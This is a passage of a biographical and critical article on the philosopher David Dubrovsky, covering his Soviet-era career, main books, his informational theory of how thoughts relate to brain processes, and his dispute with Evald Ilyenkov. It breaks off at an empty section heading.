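# David Dubrovsky: career and work of a Soviet and Russian philosopher of consciousness

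## Education, posts and main books

David Izrailevich Dubrovsky, born on 3 March 1929 in the town of Orikhiv in south-eastern Ukraine, is a Soviet and Russian philosopher of consciousness. He has spent more than sixty years studying how sensations, thoughts and wishes are connected to brain processes, and how a wish can move a muscle. Soviet writers called this the psychophysiological problem. A sensation, thought or wish has no measurable mass or position in space, while the brain processes that accompany it have both. Dubrovsky's answer is that the thought is information and the brain process is its physical carrier.

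Some readers know Dubrovsky for his long dispute with Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist philosopher with a large following, and others for his later work on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. By 2019 he had more than 3,000 citations in the Russian citation index, a figure he and the philosopher Yuri Reznik discuss in a long published conversation, *Философия как профессия и образ жизни* (Дубровский and Резник, 2019). But citations are weak evidence that anyone has tested his theory. Vladimir Shevchenko, a friend and colleague for nearly half a century, writes in *Слово о Дубровском, к 90-летию со дня рождения* (Шевченко, 2019) that many people respect Dubrovsky's work but nobody has seriously analysed his arguments.

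Almost everything on record about Dubrovsky's first forty years comes from Dubrovsky himself. His memoirs, *Воспоминания* (2nd ed.; Дубровский, 2009), cover them at book length, and he has retold parts of the story in interviews given in his eighties and nineties. The interviews agree well with one another on dates, but they also contain much remembered dialogue and guesswork about other people's motives, which nobody else has confirmed.

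### Kyiv and Donetsk

The war interrupted Dubrovsky's schooling after five grades. He worked on a collective farm and then at a lathe in a mortar factory, and in October 1943, at fourteen, he ran away to the front. In *Философия и каратэ-до. Путь к себе*, Пирожкова's interview with him for his 85th birthday, he said that a medical train took him on and that his army papers overstated his age by two years. From June 1944, he said, he served in the infantry and briefly in an anti-tank battery, where a shell left him badly concussed. After demobilisation in August 1945 he covered the missing years of school in less than two years and passed the leaving examinations as an external candidate in May 1947.

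Dubrovsky had meant to study literature, but Kyiv University had four applicants for each place in philology and only two for each place in philosophy. He applied for philosophy, though he says he knew nothing about it at the time, and nearly failed because of his English. He recalls that the examiner looked at his faded army uniform and gave him a pass.

When Dubrovsky entered philosophy in 1947, it was more a branch of state doctrine than a discipline. Soviet universities divided Marxist philosophy into historical materialism, which covered society, and dialectical materialism, which covered nature, knowledge and mind. Dialectical materialism held that matter comes first and that consciousness is the brain's "reflection" of it. Philosophers could argue about how to read these doctrines but could not openly reject them, so a disagreement about the mind could at any time lead to a charge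 of political disloyalty. There was very little room for argument in Stalin's last years. Dubrovsky remembers that open party meetings drove out the most gifted lecturers and that their replacements read from notes.

Students chose their diploma topics from an approved list, nearly all of it about the contributions of Lenin and Stalin. Dubrovsky instead proposed to trace how practical life had shaped the concepts of space and time in Egyptian hieroglyphs. Климова (2020), in *Философия сознания и осознание философии в интерьере советской эпохи*, considers this unusually wilful for the period, even though the topic seemed Marxist enough. Dubrovsky got it through after a stormy discussion and received a four out of five.

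Dubrovsky graduated from university in 1952. The psychologist Sergei Sergeev gives the year as 1949 in *Матч должен состояться при любой погоде* (Сергеев, 2024), but he must be mistaken, because Dubrovsky finished school only in 1947 and, according to every interview, was at the university until 1952.

Dubrovsky is Jewish, and he says that this kept him out of postgraduate study and college teaching in Kyiv. Soviet personnel forms recorded "nationality" under item five, and Jews with blocked careers called themselves "invalids of the fifth group". He supposes that his war service earned him a comparatively good posting, to a secondary school in Stalino (now Donetsk). In 1954 he tried for a postgraduate place at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow because he believed the capital would be fairer. Dmitry Gorsky, the examiner in dialectical materialism, asked a string of awkward questions,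 sighed and gave him a four. The examiners in historical materialism listened for three minutes and gave him a three. Dubrovsky concluded that Gorsky had instructions. He inferred this from Gorsky's sigh and uneasy manner, and never raised the matter when the two became friends twenty years later, but it fits his earlier experience in Kyiv.

At the school he taught logic and psychology, which the authorities had just added to the curriculum and removed after two years. He then taught metalwork and set up a workshop where his pupils made nuts and bolts at first, and later equipment for the physics room. Through teaching psychology he had found his subject, the relation of mind and body. He read the classics from the city library, subscribed to the journal *Voprosy Filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy") and followed the main Soviet journal of brain physiology. He had nobody to consult about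 philosophy or physiology.

In 1957 *Voprosy Filosofii*, the country's main philosophical journal, accepted Dubrovsky's article on how to define the category of chance. His earlier submissions to various places had gone unanswered, and he had not expected the journal, which then came out only six times a year, to publish a metalwork teacher. Gennady Gurgenidze, a department head there, sent the acceptance letter and asked what else he could offer. In the same year the state made philosophy compulsory in higher education. Dubrovsky was by his own account the only qualified philosopher left in Donetsk, and after some resistance the city's medical institute hired him.

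He stayed there until 1970, and the institute shaped how he worked more than any philosophy teacher did. Its party committee told him to run a philosophical seminar for the professors of clinical medicine. He chose the topic, the methodology of medical diagnosis, and led the seminar for eleven years with physicians, surgeons and one psychiatrist. In the conversation *Философия как профессия, карьера и образ жизни* (Дубровский and Резник, 2020), Dubrovsky says that the clinicians and the heads of anatomy, histology and physiology gave him a great deal, while philosophers gave him almost no support. He links his later habit of avoiding every philosophical group to those years alone.

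His candidate thesis shows how this set him back. The Soviet Union had two research degrees, which Russia still has. The candidate's degree is close to a PhD; the doctorate is a higher degree, which scholars usually earn years later, before becoming professors. For either degree, the author defends a thesis in public before a council, which appoints "official opponents" to examine it and then votes. A doctorate also needed approval from a central body in Moscow, the Higher Attestation Commission. An author who could not find a council willing to hear the thesis could not get the degree.

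By early 1960 Dubrovsky had finished a thesis on the "analytic-synthetic character" of the brain's activity. He wanted to know how the uses of "analysis" and "synthesis" in logic, psychology and Pavlov's physiology were related. In Pavlov's physiology, the terms referred to how the brain takes stimuli apart and joins them into new connections. Over two years, the philosophy faculty of Kyiv University and two other philosophy departments in the city discussed the thesis, and all three concluded that it was not philosophical.

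Dubrovsky came to Kyiv one last time to collect the manuscript, and an acquaintance suggested trying the physiologists. He took the thesis summary to Alexander Makarchenko, director of the Institute of Higher Nervous Activity of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. Makarchenko read it for about ten minutes, said it looked interesting and passed it to a senior researcher, Nikolai Gorbach, who liked it. The next day Makarchenko telephoned the rector of Kyiv University, asked him gruffly why his philosophers were holding up good dissertations, and told him to sort it out. Two months later, in 1962, Dubrovsky defended the thesis, with Gorbach as one of his opponents.

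Dubrovsky is the only source for this story. If true, it explains why he kept looking to scientists for judgement and protection. Klimova writes that other younger philosophers also saw science as an authority that offered a path to freedom, and describes the philosophy of consciousness as the least dogmatic area of Soviet philosophy after Stalin's death.

### Moscow

Dubrovsky had worked out the main lines of his theory by the early 1960s, and by early 1967 he had turned them into a doctoral thesis. He had to defend it three times in Rostov and a fourth time before the Attestation Commission, during the quarrel with Ilyenkov's supporters. He received the degree in May 1969.

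The doctorate made his position in Donetsk worse. He was now the first doctor of philosophy in the city, in a department whose head had no research degree and, Dubrovsky says, feared for his post. The department ordered him to teach historical materialism, which he had always avoided, and he refused. Alexander Spirkin, an opponent at his doctoral defence who had become a friend, expected to direct a new Institute of Psychology in Moscow and had promised to hire him, so Dubrovsky resigned and went to Moscow. Spirkin then lost the directorship to another candidate, and for three months one Moscow college after another promised Dubrovsky a job and withdrew the offer. His borrowed money ran out, and Shevchenko remembers him considering work as a loader.

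Friends introduced Dubrovsky to Vladimir Gott, the editor-in-chief of *Filosofskie Nauki* ("Philosophical Sciences"), who knew his articles and hired him immediately. Dubrovsky began as an ordinary editor who also taught part-time, and then became head of the journal's department of dialectical materialism, logic and the philosophy of science. The salary for that post came from a professorship at Moscow State University, so the appointment also made him a professor in the university's philosophy faculty. Gott's standing with the party later saved Dubrovsky's jobs at both the journal and the university.

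Accounts differ slightly on the date of the move and on Dubrovsky's first post. Sergeev says he moved in 1969 and started as deputy editor-in-chief. Dubrovsky gives 1970, which matches Klimova's dates for his time at the medical institute, and Shevchenko says that he and Dubrovsky joined the journal at almost the same time in 1971. Dubrovsky most likely moved in 1970 and got the permanent post some months later. Sergeev is almost certainly wrong about the title, since both Dubrovsky and Shevchenko say Dubrovsky was a department head, and Dubrovsky names Shevchenko as one of the deputies.

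After sixteen years at the journal, he moved to the Institute of Philosophy of the Academy of Sciences, which had turned him away in 1954. He joined around 1988. That year comes from the interview with Пирожкова, the only source with an explicit date, but in April 2019 he said he had been there for 32 years, which would make it 1987. He worked in the sector for the theory of knowledge and could spend most of his working day on research for the first time. His early work there included two collections compiled with neuroscientists, in 1990 and 1994. Roger Sperry, the American neurobiologist and Nobel laureate, sent an article for the second. From 2005 he helped run the Academy's council on the methodology of artificial intelligence.

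In his nineties he returned to *Filosofskie Nauki* as editor-in-chief. Sergeev counts 55 years from his first arrival there, which suggests that he returned in 2024 or shortly before. The latest dated list of his posts is in *Давиду Израилевичу Дубровскому* (Мариносян, 2024), the journal's greeting for his birthday in March 2024. It names him as the journal's editor-in-chief, chief research fellow at the Institute of Philosophy, professor at Moscow State University and deputy chairman of the council on artificial intelligence. He turned 97 in March 2026. No notice of his death has been found, nor has any confirmation from 2025 or 2026 that he still holds these posts.

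### Main books

Soviet publishers expected a philosophy book to quote Marx, Engels and Lenin and to mention the latest party congress. An author who did this could then often say more or less what he liked. Dubrovsky told Klimova that the publisher Mysl delayed *The Problem of the Ideal* for three years because it had too few such quotations and nothing about Brezhnev. He added six quotations, and the book came out. He says he removed them for the second edition, although he had told Pirozhkova that he deliberately left the original text unchanged in that edition.

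His main books, with titles in translation, are these:

- *Mental Phenomena and the Brain* (Nauka, 1971). This is almost the whole of the doctoral thesis, and the first full statement of the theory. The Academy's council on cybernetics recommended it for publication.
- *Information, Consciousness, Brain* (Vysshaya Shkola, 1980; enlarged edition, URSS, 2021). The first half is a critique of the English-speaking philosophers who identified mental states with physical ones, among them Herbert Feigl, J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong. In the second half he works out what it would take to decode a thought from brain activity.
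- *The Problem of the Ideal* (Mysl, 1983; enlarged edition, Kanon+, 2002, with *Subjective Reality* added to the title). "The ideal" was the Soviet Marxist term for the non-material side of thought and culture. Here Dubrovsky replied to Ilyenkov's camp and defended individual consciousness as a subject for philosophy, where they would have left it to psychology.
- *Deception: A Philosophical-Psychological Analysis* (Rey, 1994; enlarged edition, Kanon+, 2010).
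- *Consciousness, Brain, Artificial Intelligence* (Strategiya-Tsentr, 2007). The volume includes his articles against John Searle, Daniel Dennett, Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers, the best-known English-speaking writers on consciousness.
- *The Problem of "Consciousness and Brain": A Theoretical Solution* (Kanon+, 2015). At 208 pages this is the most compact version of the theory. He set it out in numbered points so that critics could attack them one at a time, and it is the one he recommends to new readers.
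- *The Problem of Consciousness: Theory and Criticism of Alternative Conceptions* (LENAND, 2019). He describes these 400 pages as the sum of fifty years' work.

The book on deception is unlike the others. It grew from articles he published in *Filosofskie Nauki* during perestroika, and he admits that the first edition was somewhat fragmentary; the second is nearly three times as long. He was surprised that no Soviet philosopher had written a book on the subject. His interest in individual consciousness again drew him to it, because people deceive themselves as well as others. He came to see self-deception as a way of making up for limited knowledge and a weak will.

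He also holds that deceiving someone can be right. Around 2009 the Institute's ethics researchers debated Kant's essay on lying, in which Kant argues that it is wrong to lie even to protect a friend from a murderer. Dubrovsky and the ethicist Ruben Apresyan attacked Kant's position, and Abdusalam Guseinov and others defended it. Apresyan published the exchange as a book in 2011. But Dubrovsky counted plagiarism among the most dangerous forms of deception in scholarship. According to Sergeev, some years after the enlarged edition appeared, Dubrovsky found his own book published under the names of other people, some of whom wrote about research ethics.

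## The theory of how thoughts are related to the brain

Dubrovsky asks how a decision, which has no mass or location, is connected to brain activity, which has both. He also asks how something without physical properties can move the body, as when someone decides to vote for a motion and raises an arm. He set out his answers for English-speaking readers in *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical Solution of Its Main Questions* (Dubrovsky, 2019), a paper in *AIMS Neuroscience*.

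Dubrovsky calls what a person is aware of in experience "subjective reality". It includes sensations, feelings, thoughts, wishes and efforts of will, as well as the self that has them. We describe a decision by its purpose, meaning and value, but neurons by their mass, energy and position, and neither description can be logically derived from the other. English-speaking philosophers call this the explanatory gap. Dubrovsky looked for a concept that applies to both sides of the gap and chose information, because a message has both a physical form and a meaning, and can direct someone's actions. He uses "information" in the ordinary sense he finds in Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to mean the content of a message or signal.

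The theory has three premises:

1. Information always has a physical carrier and does not exist apart from it.
2. The same information can have carriers with quite different physical properties. A forecast of rain can be spoken, written or tapped out in Morse code. This is the invariance principle.
3. An experience can be treated as information. Seeing an object, for instance, is information about that object.

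Dubrovsky says that nothing in experience has refuted the first two. He calls the third an agreement, which he thinks both everyday life and science support. The rest of the theory depends on the third.

If the decision to raise an arm is information, it must have a carrier, and neuroscience suggests that the carrier is a pattern of activity in a network of neurons. Dubrovsky labels the information A and the carrier X. A and X occur together, have the same cause and correspond to each other, but X does not cause A. He calls this relation "code dependence". The letters in "rain" mean rain because of the history of English, not because of their shape. In the same way, evolution and a person's own learning have tied a certain brain pattern to a certain content, and a different pattern could have carried the same content. The tie may last for a single occasion, a lifetime or the whole history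 of a species.

### How a decision moves the arm

To answer the second question, Dubrovsky gives the example of a student who comes when a teacher says "Come up to me!" The teacher could have got the same result with other words or a gesture, so the physical properties of the sound do not explain why the student came, although some physical signal was needed. Dubrovsky calls this information causation and regards mental causation as one kind of it.

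Dubrovsky's example of a voluntary act is pressing the button of a desk lamp. The decision acts as a programme, and its carrier sets off a chain of code transformations. Each brain system passes on a signal that the next can use directly, until the muscles contract. Other systems meanwhile adjust the supply of energy. In *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation* (Dubrovsky, 2025), he says that in physical causation the mass, energy and position of the cause determine the effect, while in information causation an established code dependence determines it. His simplest example of information causation is a conditioned reflex.

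One thought can also bring about another. The voter thinks of the motion and then of the colleague who proposed it. If X is the carrier of the first thought and Y is the carrier of the second, moving from one thought to the other means changing X into Y. People can often choose what to think about next, so they can often control their own brain codes, though they don't feel the neurons involved. This is Dubrovsky's account of free will. He adds that people can extend such control, as yogis do when they change their heart rate.

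A part of the brain that Dubrovsky calls the Ego-system exercises this control. He takes the idea from Antonio Damasio and other neuroscientists. The Ego-system holds a person's inherited and acquired dispositions, and it organises itself. Its choices therefore have causes, but many of these are its own programmes, so Dubrovsky concludes that free will is compatible with a deterministic brain.

Many philosophers would accept that much. Opponents would ask where the Ego-system got its programmes, since a person chooses neither genes nor early upbringing, and the 2019 paper does not address this. Dubrovsky also argues that people who deny free will disown responsibility for everything they do, including the denial. This may embarrass them, but it does not show that they are wrong. He makes the fairly modest claim that people have free will in some cases and often cannot control pain and strong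 emotion.

### What it would take to decode a thought

The voter understands the decision without having to decipher it. Dubrovsky calls such a code "natural" for the person who uses it. But the voter knows nothing about where the carrier is or how it works, and in that respect the code is "alien", like an unknown language. Information never exists without some code, so decoding can only mean turning an alien code into a natural one. A scientist might turn brain signals into text or a picture, which other people can then understand without effort.

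A researcher can try to connect a thought with brain activity in two ways. One is to start from recorded brain activity and try to work out that the person has decided to raise an arm. The other is to ask someone to make that decision and then look for the activity that carries it. Dubrovsky thinks the second task is harder, because the invariance principle allows the same information to have several carriers. Brain researchers mostly face this second task, since they start from an experience the subject reports.

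Dubrovsky wants researchers to begin with very small pieces of experience, which are much easier to isolate than a decision. One example is a white square on a black background, flashed in a dark room for the shortest time at which a person can see it. The experience's carrier in the brain must be active in the same short interval, which narrows the search. Researchers can repeat the test on one person to find what stays the same from trial to trial, and then test other people to find what they have in common.

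Dubrovsky also lists what a model of the code must include. Every experience involves memory and a division between "I" and "not-I". It also has a time, a content, a form, a relation to truth, a value and a degree of activity. The voter's decision happens at a certain moment, is about raising an arm, and has the form of a decision rather than a perception. The voter accepts or doubts the beliefs behind it, cares more or less about the result, and feels some urge to act. Dubrovsky expects to find a brain mechanism for each of these features.

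His own principles make this step doubtful. Codes need not resemble what they encode. For example, the word "big" is shorter than the word "microscopic". If the link between a thought and its carrier is a product of history, the structure of the thought may be a poor guide to the structure of the carrier. The time of the experience is the safest clue to the carrier, because he holds that the experience and its carrier occur together.

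Dubrovsky cites two experiments with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, as evidence that decoding has begun. In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed simple images from the brain activity of people looking at them, and in 2011, Nishimoto and colleagues did the same for film clips. Neither experiment depended on his theory. Dubrovsky calls such work a first step because a scan reflects the underlying code only indirectly.

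Dubrovsky compares deciphering the brain's code for thoughts with reading the genetic code, because both codes arose partly by chance and then became fixed, and whoever can read either code may learn to change what it controls. In the 2019 conversation with Reznik, he gives the two tasks the same strategic importance. The comparison is limited because a code for a thought might hold for only one person or for a few hours, whereas the genetic code has lasted as long as life on Earth, so biologists who read it in one organism could use it in others. Dubrovsky also sees a danger that geneticists did not face in this form. Society relies on people being unable to see into one another's minds, and he asks what would happen if some became "open" while others stayed "closed".

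The central idea hardly changed after the 1971 book. In 1980 Dubrovsky added a long analysis of information itself, in which he worked out the invariance principle and code dependence in detail. By 2015 he had reduced the theory to its three premises and a series of conclusions, including those on free will.

### Identity theory, functionalism and Chalmers

An identity theorist would say that the decision to raise an arm is identical to brain process X. Dubrovsky objects that the same decision could have had another carrier, and that X has mass and a location, which the decision lacks. He is much closer to functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who define a mental state by what it does and so allow different materials to support it. Dubrovsky relies on the same idea, which he calls "isofunctionalism of systems" and credits to Alan Turing. In the 2019 paper he infers from it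 that a non-biological system could in theory have subjective reality, a conclusion he later applied to artificial intelligence.

Other philosophers disagree about how to classify Dubrovsky's theory. Anastasia Zhudina, a postgraduate at Moscow State University who attended his lectures, called it functionalist in the title of a 2024 article. In another article that year, *Informational Concepts of Consciousness by D.I. Dubrovsky and D. Chalmers* (Zhudina, 2024), she concluded that it is a version of identity theory in the terms of English-language philosophy. Pyotr Abramov reviewed the 2015 book in *Strong and Problematic Aspects of the Information Concept of Consciousness* (Abramov, 2017) and wondered whether Dubrovsky, who calls himself a materialist, was a dualist, since he holds that experiences can't be reduced to anything physical and can change the physical world.

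In his articles on Nagel, Searle, Dennett and Chalmers, Dubrovsky is most favourable to Nagel, whose discussion of the two vocabularies he used for his own theory. He thinks Nagel and Searle both argue well against identity theory. According to Abramov, one of Dubrovsky's general complaints is that Searle, Dennett and Chalmers rely heavily on the word "physical" without analysing it properly.

Abramov makes the same complaint about Dubrovsky, who spent about 90 pages of the 1980 book on the physical but never settled whether mass and location are what make a thing physical. Physicists study photons, for example, though photons have no mass. The gap is serious because Dubrovsky's puzzle starts from the claim that thoughts lack properties like mass and location.

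Dubrovsky is most often compared with Chalmers, since both men treat consciousness as information. But Zhudina shows that they use the word differently. Chalmers starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical notion, in which information is a selection from a range of possible states, regardless of what those states mean. He suggests that the same information can have both a physical and an experienced side. For Dubrovsky, information has meaning and use, and he prefers the view that it exists only in self-organising systems such as organisms. He rejects Chalmers's sympathy for panpsychism, the view that experience is found throughout nature, and calls it dualism in effect.

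Dubrovsky is touchy about suggestions that he borrowed from Chalmers, and points out that he defended his first thesis in 1962, four years before Chalmers was born. This rules out borrowing, but it does not make him the author of Chalmers's theory. The two get on well. Abramov says that when Chalmers lectured in Moscow in June 2016, he gave more attention to Dubrovsky than to any other Russian thinker.

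### Why information should be felt

It seems the voter's brain could carry the information "raise the arm" and move the arm without the voter feeling anything. Much of the brain's work happens without feeling. Chalmers calls explaining attention, self-report and the control of behaviour "easy" problems, and calls the question of why any feeling accompanies them the "hard problem".

Dubrovsky explains the origin of experience through evolution. In his account, the cells of the first many-celled organisms had their own programmes, evolved over hundreds of millions of years. An organism that moved about had to coordinate its cells quickly without destroying those programmes. Moving animals therefore developed a central control, which receives information in the form of experience. Plants do not move about and never developed minds.

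Dubrovsky suggests that information becomes available to the self in two steps. The first brings information to the Ego-system "in the dark", and the second produces information about that information. An animal can then try out an action before performing it, just as a voter can imagine raising an arm and decide against it. It needs no information about its own neurons to do this, which is why nobody feels them. To explain the mechanism, Dubrovsky draws on the physiologist Alexei Ivanitsky, who proposed that a sensation arises when signals from the senses meet in the cortex with remembered information about their importance.

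This might explain why fast central control was useful, but not why the control has to be felt, because both steps could apparently happen without any experience. Zhudina similarly argues that what Dubrovsky calls subjective reality matches what Chalmers calls awareness, meaning access to information that a person can use to guide behaviour. Dubrovsky describes the experience of red or of pain by what usually causes it and what it leads a person to do. She concludes that he may be able to solve the easy problems of consciousness.

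Dubrovsky replies that the line between easy and hard problems is artificial, since nobody can study subjective reality from the outside. He also complains that Zhudina's later criticism overlooks his proposed solution. But the objection stands, because in the 2019 paper he leaves it to neuroscience to find out how brain processes produce experience, and his third premise already assumes that an experience is a kind of information.

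### Whether the carrier does all the work

The arm goes up because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of activity in X. If every step has a sufficient physical cause, nothing is left for the content of the decision to cause. This argument assumes what philosophers call the causal closure of the physical.

Dubrovsky rejects the causal closure of the physical world. He says that physical causes cannot explain an economic crisis or an act of self-sacrifice. He bases this on the invariance principle, arguing that if different carriers have the same effect, their physical properties cannot explain it. Abramov is sympathetic but finds the argument underdeveloped. He points out that a natural disaster may help to cause an economic crisis, so physical causes may be part of the explanation in that example. He also notes that Dubrovsky has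 no detailed treatment of overdetermination, where one event has two causes and either would have been enough.

The invariance principle establishes that we have to mention what signals mean to explain why a spoken request, a written note and a nod all lead people to raise their arms. It does not follow that X lacked the physical power to raise this arm on this particular occasion. Dubrovsky nearly admits this when he says that mental phenomena act on the brain in the sense that their carriers act on other brain systems.

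Zhudina pressed this point in a third article, published in 2025. According to Dubrovsky's reply in the same issue of *Filosofskie Nauki*, she argued that if mental events always have brain carriers, the theory collapses into identity theory. He answers that he never believed in thoughts without brains, and that having a carrier is different from being one. He is right about the difference, since a novel is not the paper it is printed on, but he still has to explain what the content does that the carrier does not. The reply is rather condescending, as he recommends his own books to her and says that even criticism at her level is useful.

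Dubrovsky says the most detailed earlier critique came from the philosopher Vadim Vasilyev, in a 2009 book. The critique was harsh and so was Dubrovsky's reply, but the two stayed on good terms. Vasilyev later helped get the 1980 book reissued and praised it on the cover for anticipating many modern theories. Dubrovsky also credits useful criticism to Svetlana Nagumanova and Andrei Alekseev, whose doctoral work he advised. So Shevchenko's remark that nobody had seriously analysed Dubrovsky's arguments was too strong even in 2019.

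### Reception

In *Mind and Brain* (Dubrovsky, 2024), the self-report he wrote at 95, Dubrovsky names two eminent supporters. János Szentágothai, a neurophysiologist and president of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, read a summary of his ideas at a congress in Düsseldorf, wrote to him and organised a symposium on the theory, which Dubrovsky could not attend. Roger Sperry noticed the English edition of his work that a Moscow publisher brought out in 1988. Dubrovsky quotes neither man, so it is hard to tell whether they accepted the whole argument or just liked the general approach. He also says that two neurophysiology textbooks include the theory, but does not name them.

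The 2019 paper grew out of an article on free will, which a journal had translated into English without his knowledge. In the conversation with Reznik, dated April 2019, he said that three foreign journals had then asked him for an article, but in the self-report he puts the number at more than ten. He wrote for one that had asked twice. He says he then received about 500 letters by 2024, including 26 invitations to speak at conferences and more than 20 to join editorial boards, and he answered none of them.

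Dubrovsky does not say how many of the invitations were mass mailings, but probably a large share were, since conference organisers and journals in need of contributors routinely write to anyone who has just published. The invitations came from fields as remote as neurosurgery, neuroimmunology and neuropharmacology. He takes this as a sign that all of neuroscience is short of theory, but bulk email would also explain it. He has put a selection of the letters on his website. In the self-report he mentions favourable comments from editors and some authors, but describes no letter that discusses one of his arguments.

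Citations would be better evidence, but Dubrovsky gives no figure for the 2019 paper. The 3,000 citations in the Russian index cover all his work, including his books on other subjects. His h-index there was 22 in 2019, meaning that 22 of his publications had at least 22 citations each. Interest inside Russia has grown recently. *Current Discussions About the "Consciousness – Brain" Problem* (Malofeykin, 2025), by a postgraduate at RUDN University in Moscow, recommends the theory as a source of ideas for designing intelligent systems but does not test it. Dubrovsky says that in 35 years at the Institute of Philosophy no colleague remarked on the theory's importance, and that the letters from abroad therefore comforted him.

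## The dispute with Evald Ilyenkov and its effect on Dubrovsky's career

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) was a Marxist philosopher and the son of a Stalin Prize-winning writer. In the 1950s he and a colleague, Valentin Korovikov, argued that philosophers should study knowledge rather than the world in general, and Moscow University forced Ilyenkov out. *"Дело Ильенкова" и "дело Зиновьева"* (Иллеш, 2017) describes his first book's path to print as "dramatic". But as Klimova points out, the Institute of Philosophy then hired him, and he went on publishing, took his doctorate and won the Academy of Sciences' Chernyshevsky Prize in 1965. He killed himself in 1979. Many younger philosophers admired him for having suffered for independent thought, so a critic of Ilyenkov could easily look like an ally of the party hardliners.

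Dubrovsky told Klimova that he had always respected Ilyenkov as a philosopher. He is much ruder in his memoirs, where he calls Ilyenkov gifted but incredibly ambitious, and says Ilyenkov knew only Marx, Hegel and perhaps Spinoza.

### Two views of the ideal

Ilyenkov wrote the entry on the ideal for the Soviet *Philosophical Encyclopedia*, and Dubrovsky says it spurred him to work on the subject. For Ilyenkov, the ideal exists in the "forms and norms of culture", which people have made together and which do not depend on any one person's mind. Language shows the appeal of this view, since a child does not invent grammar but learns it by talking to others, and can get it wrong. Similarly, a banknote keeps its value while its owner is asleep. Nobody could discover the rules of grammar or the value of money by examining one brain, because people learn both through shared activity. Ilyenkov therefore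 left individual consciousness to psychologists and regarded the psychophysiological problem as a pseudo-problem left over from positivism.

For Dubrovsky, the ideal exists only as the subjective reality of individuals, so a law book that nobody can read is just paper and ink. In the 2019 conversation with Reznik, he argues that cultural norms have no force until many people take them in, and that each person understands them a little differently. He also argues that the norms began in somebody's mind and that we often know whose, as with Marxist ideology.

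Dubrovsky distinguishes the content of a shared idea from the way it exists. A historian can work out the content of an abandoned ideology from archives, but explaining why it once influenced people and later stopped requires asking how many individuals believed it and how strongly. The distinction also mattered politically because the Soviet state gave priority to social consciousness and confined individual thought to the official ideology.

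Much of what Dubrovsky and Ilyenkov say is compatible. Norms need minds, as Dubrovsky argues, but they don't depend on any particular mind, as Ilyenkov argues, which is why we can use them to correct individuals. A banknote would become worthless if everybody stopped accepting it, but one person's refusal makes no difference. Ilyenkov uses "the ideal" to mean the shared content that a person has to learn, while Dubrovsky uses it to mean the experience of thinking that content, so each treats the other's theory as a bad answer to his own question. They do disagree about whether philosophers should study individual experience at all, and about how much of a person comes from society.

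Ilyenkov's defenders and Dubrovsky also fail to answer each other's arguments about the brain. In *К 50-летию дискуссии с Э.В. Ильенковым по проблеме идеального* (Дубровский, 2023), Dubrovsky discusses the philosopher David Bakhurst, who has defended Ilyenkov for decades. Bakhurst holds that thoughts belong to a person and not to a brain, and that they are wherever the person is, perhaps in a library or a pub. Dubrovsky replies that when Bakhurst sees a familiar face, the image lasts only as long as a certain brain process does, so we may as well ascribe it to the brain too. This doesn't follow, since nobody can run without legs, yet it is the person who runs. But in the passages Dubrovsky quotes, Bakhurst gives no reason to think that research on the brain process is a waste of time.

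### From "Brain and Psyche" to the doctorate

The dispute began over the relation between brain and psyche and only later turned to the ideal. In August 1968 *Voprosy Filosofii* published Dubrovsky's article "Brain and Psyche", in which he accused Ilyenkov and his ally Feliks Mikhailov of dismissing the psychophysiological problem and denying that genes play any part in forming a personality. Gurgenidze had asked him for the article and had to get it past the editorial board, which discussed it twice. Alexei Leontiev, then the most powerful psychologist in the country, opposed publication.

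Ilyenkov answered in the November issue with "Psyche and Brain". He insisted that society forms the personality one hundred per cent, not ninety or even ninety-nine. Dubrovsky replied in March 1969. Dubrovsky says he had never denied that upbringing and culture matter most, but his opponents called him a "biologiser" anyway. He thought they were ignoring a large body of evidence, including the striking similarities between identical twins raised apart.

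Whether the twins count against Ilyenkov depends on what he meant by personality. If he meant only what people get from culture, then "one hundred per cent" is true by definition and twin studies cannot refute it. If he included temperament and ability, he was making a factual claim, and the twins are strong evidence against it. Dubrovsky took him in the second sense, probably fairly, because a definition would not need proof and Ilyenkov later offered an educational experiment as proof of his view.

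The journal printed more than ten articles on the dispute, and Dubrovsky says that the great majority of the authors supported him. He and Ilyenkov knew each other but never debated in person. The ideal became the main subject of the dispute only later. Dubrovsky's fullest answer, *The Problem of the Ideal*, came out in 1983, four years after Ilyenkov's death.

The dispute came at a bad time for Dubrovsky, who was about to defend his doctoral thesis in Rostov, and his friends called him suicidal. Yuri Zhdanov, the rector of Rostov University and a former son-in-law of Stalin, was a friend and supporter of Ilyenkov. Klimova, who studied there, remembers that nearly all the leading teachers sided with Ilyenkov and still spoke of Dubrovsky with distrust ten years later. Ilyenkov's reply appeared about two weeks before the defence. Dubrovsky's memoirs are the only source for what happened next.

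About 200 people attended Dubrovsky's dissertation defence on 10 December 1968, which lasted eight hours. He won by two votes, but the ballot box held 22 papers although only 21 council members had voted. The rules required a new vote, but the three tellers agreed to keep quiet about the extra paper. Dubrovsky then gave the customary banquet for fifty guests, including several of his opponents.

By nine the next morning, the regional party committee had received a letter of complaint. The council met again at eleven. Two of Dubrovsky's supporters were missing, and somebody had brought in an elderly member who had not attended the defence. This time Dubrovsky lost by one vote. About two weeks later, a third meeting annulled both results.

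Dubrovsky is sure that Ilyenkov's supporters planted the extra paper. He has no direct proof, though the complaint came suspiciously fast. He does not think Ilyenkov himself was involved.

Zhdanov advised him to withdraw the thesis and submit it in Moscow. Dubrovsky refused, partly because he would have had to start the procedure again and was already in debt. He defended the thesis on 18 February 1969 before a council that included some new members. Only eight of its 24 members were philosophers; the others were party historians and lawyers. The main opponent, Artavazd Minasyan, accused him of positivism and of abandoning Marxism. Dubrovsky replied that he could find such departures on every page of Minasyan's own book. The defence lasted six hours and was successful.

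His opponents then got the Attestation Commission to send the thesis to a hostile reviewer, who wrote 22 pages against it. Another reviewer wrote five pages in favour. The commission called Dubrovsky in, asked a few questions and approved the degree.

Dubrovsky usually says he defended the thesis three times in Rostov, but in his memoirs he describes two defences with a repeat vote in between. The annulled result delayed him by about ten weeks, and the hostile review by perhaps another couple of months.

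### The Zagorsk experiment

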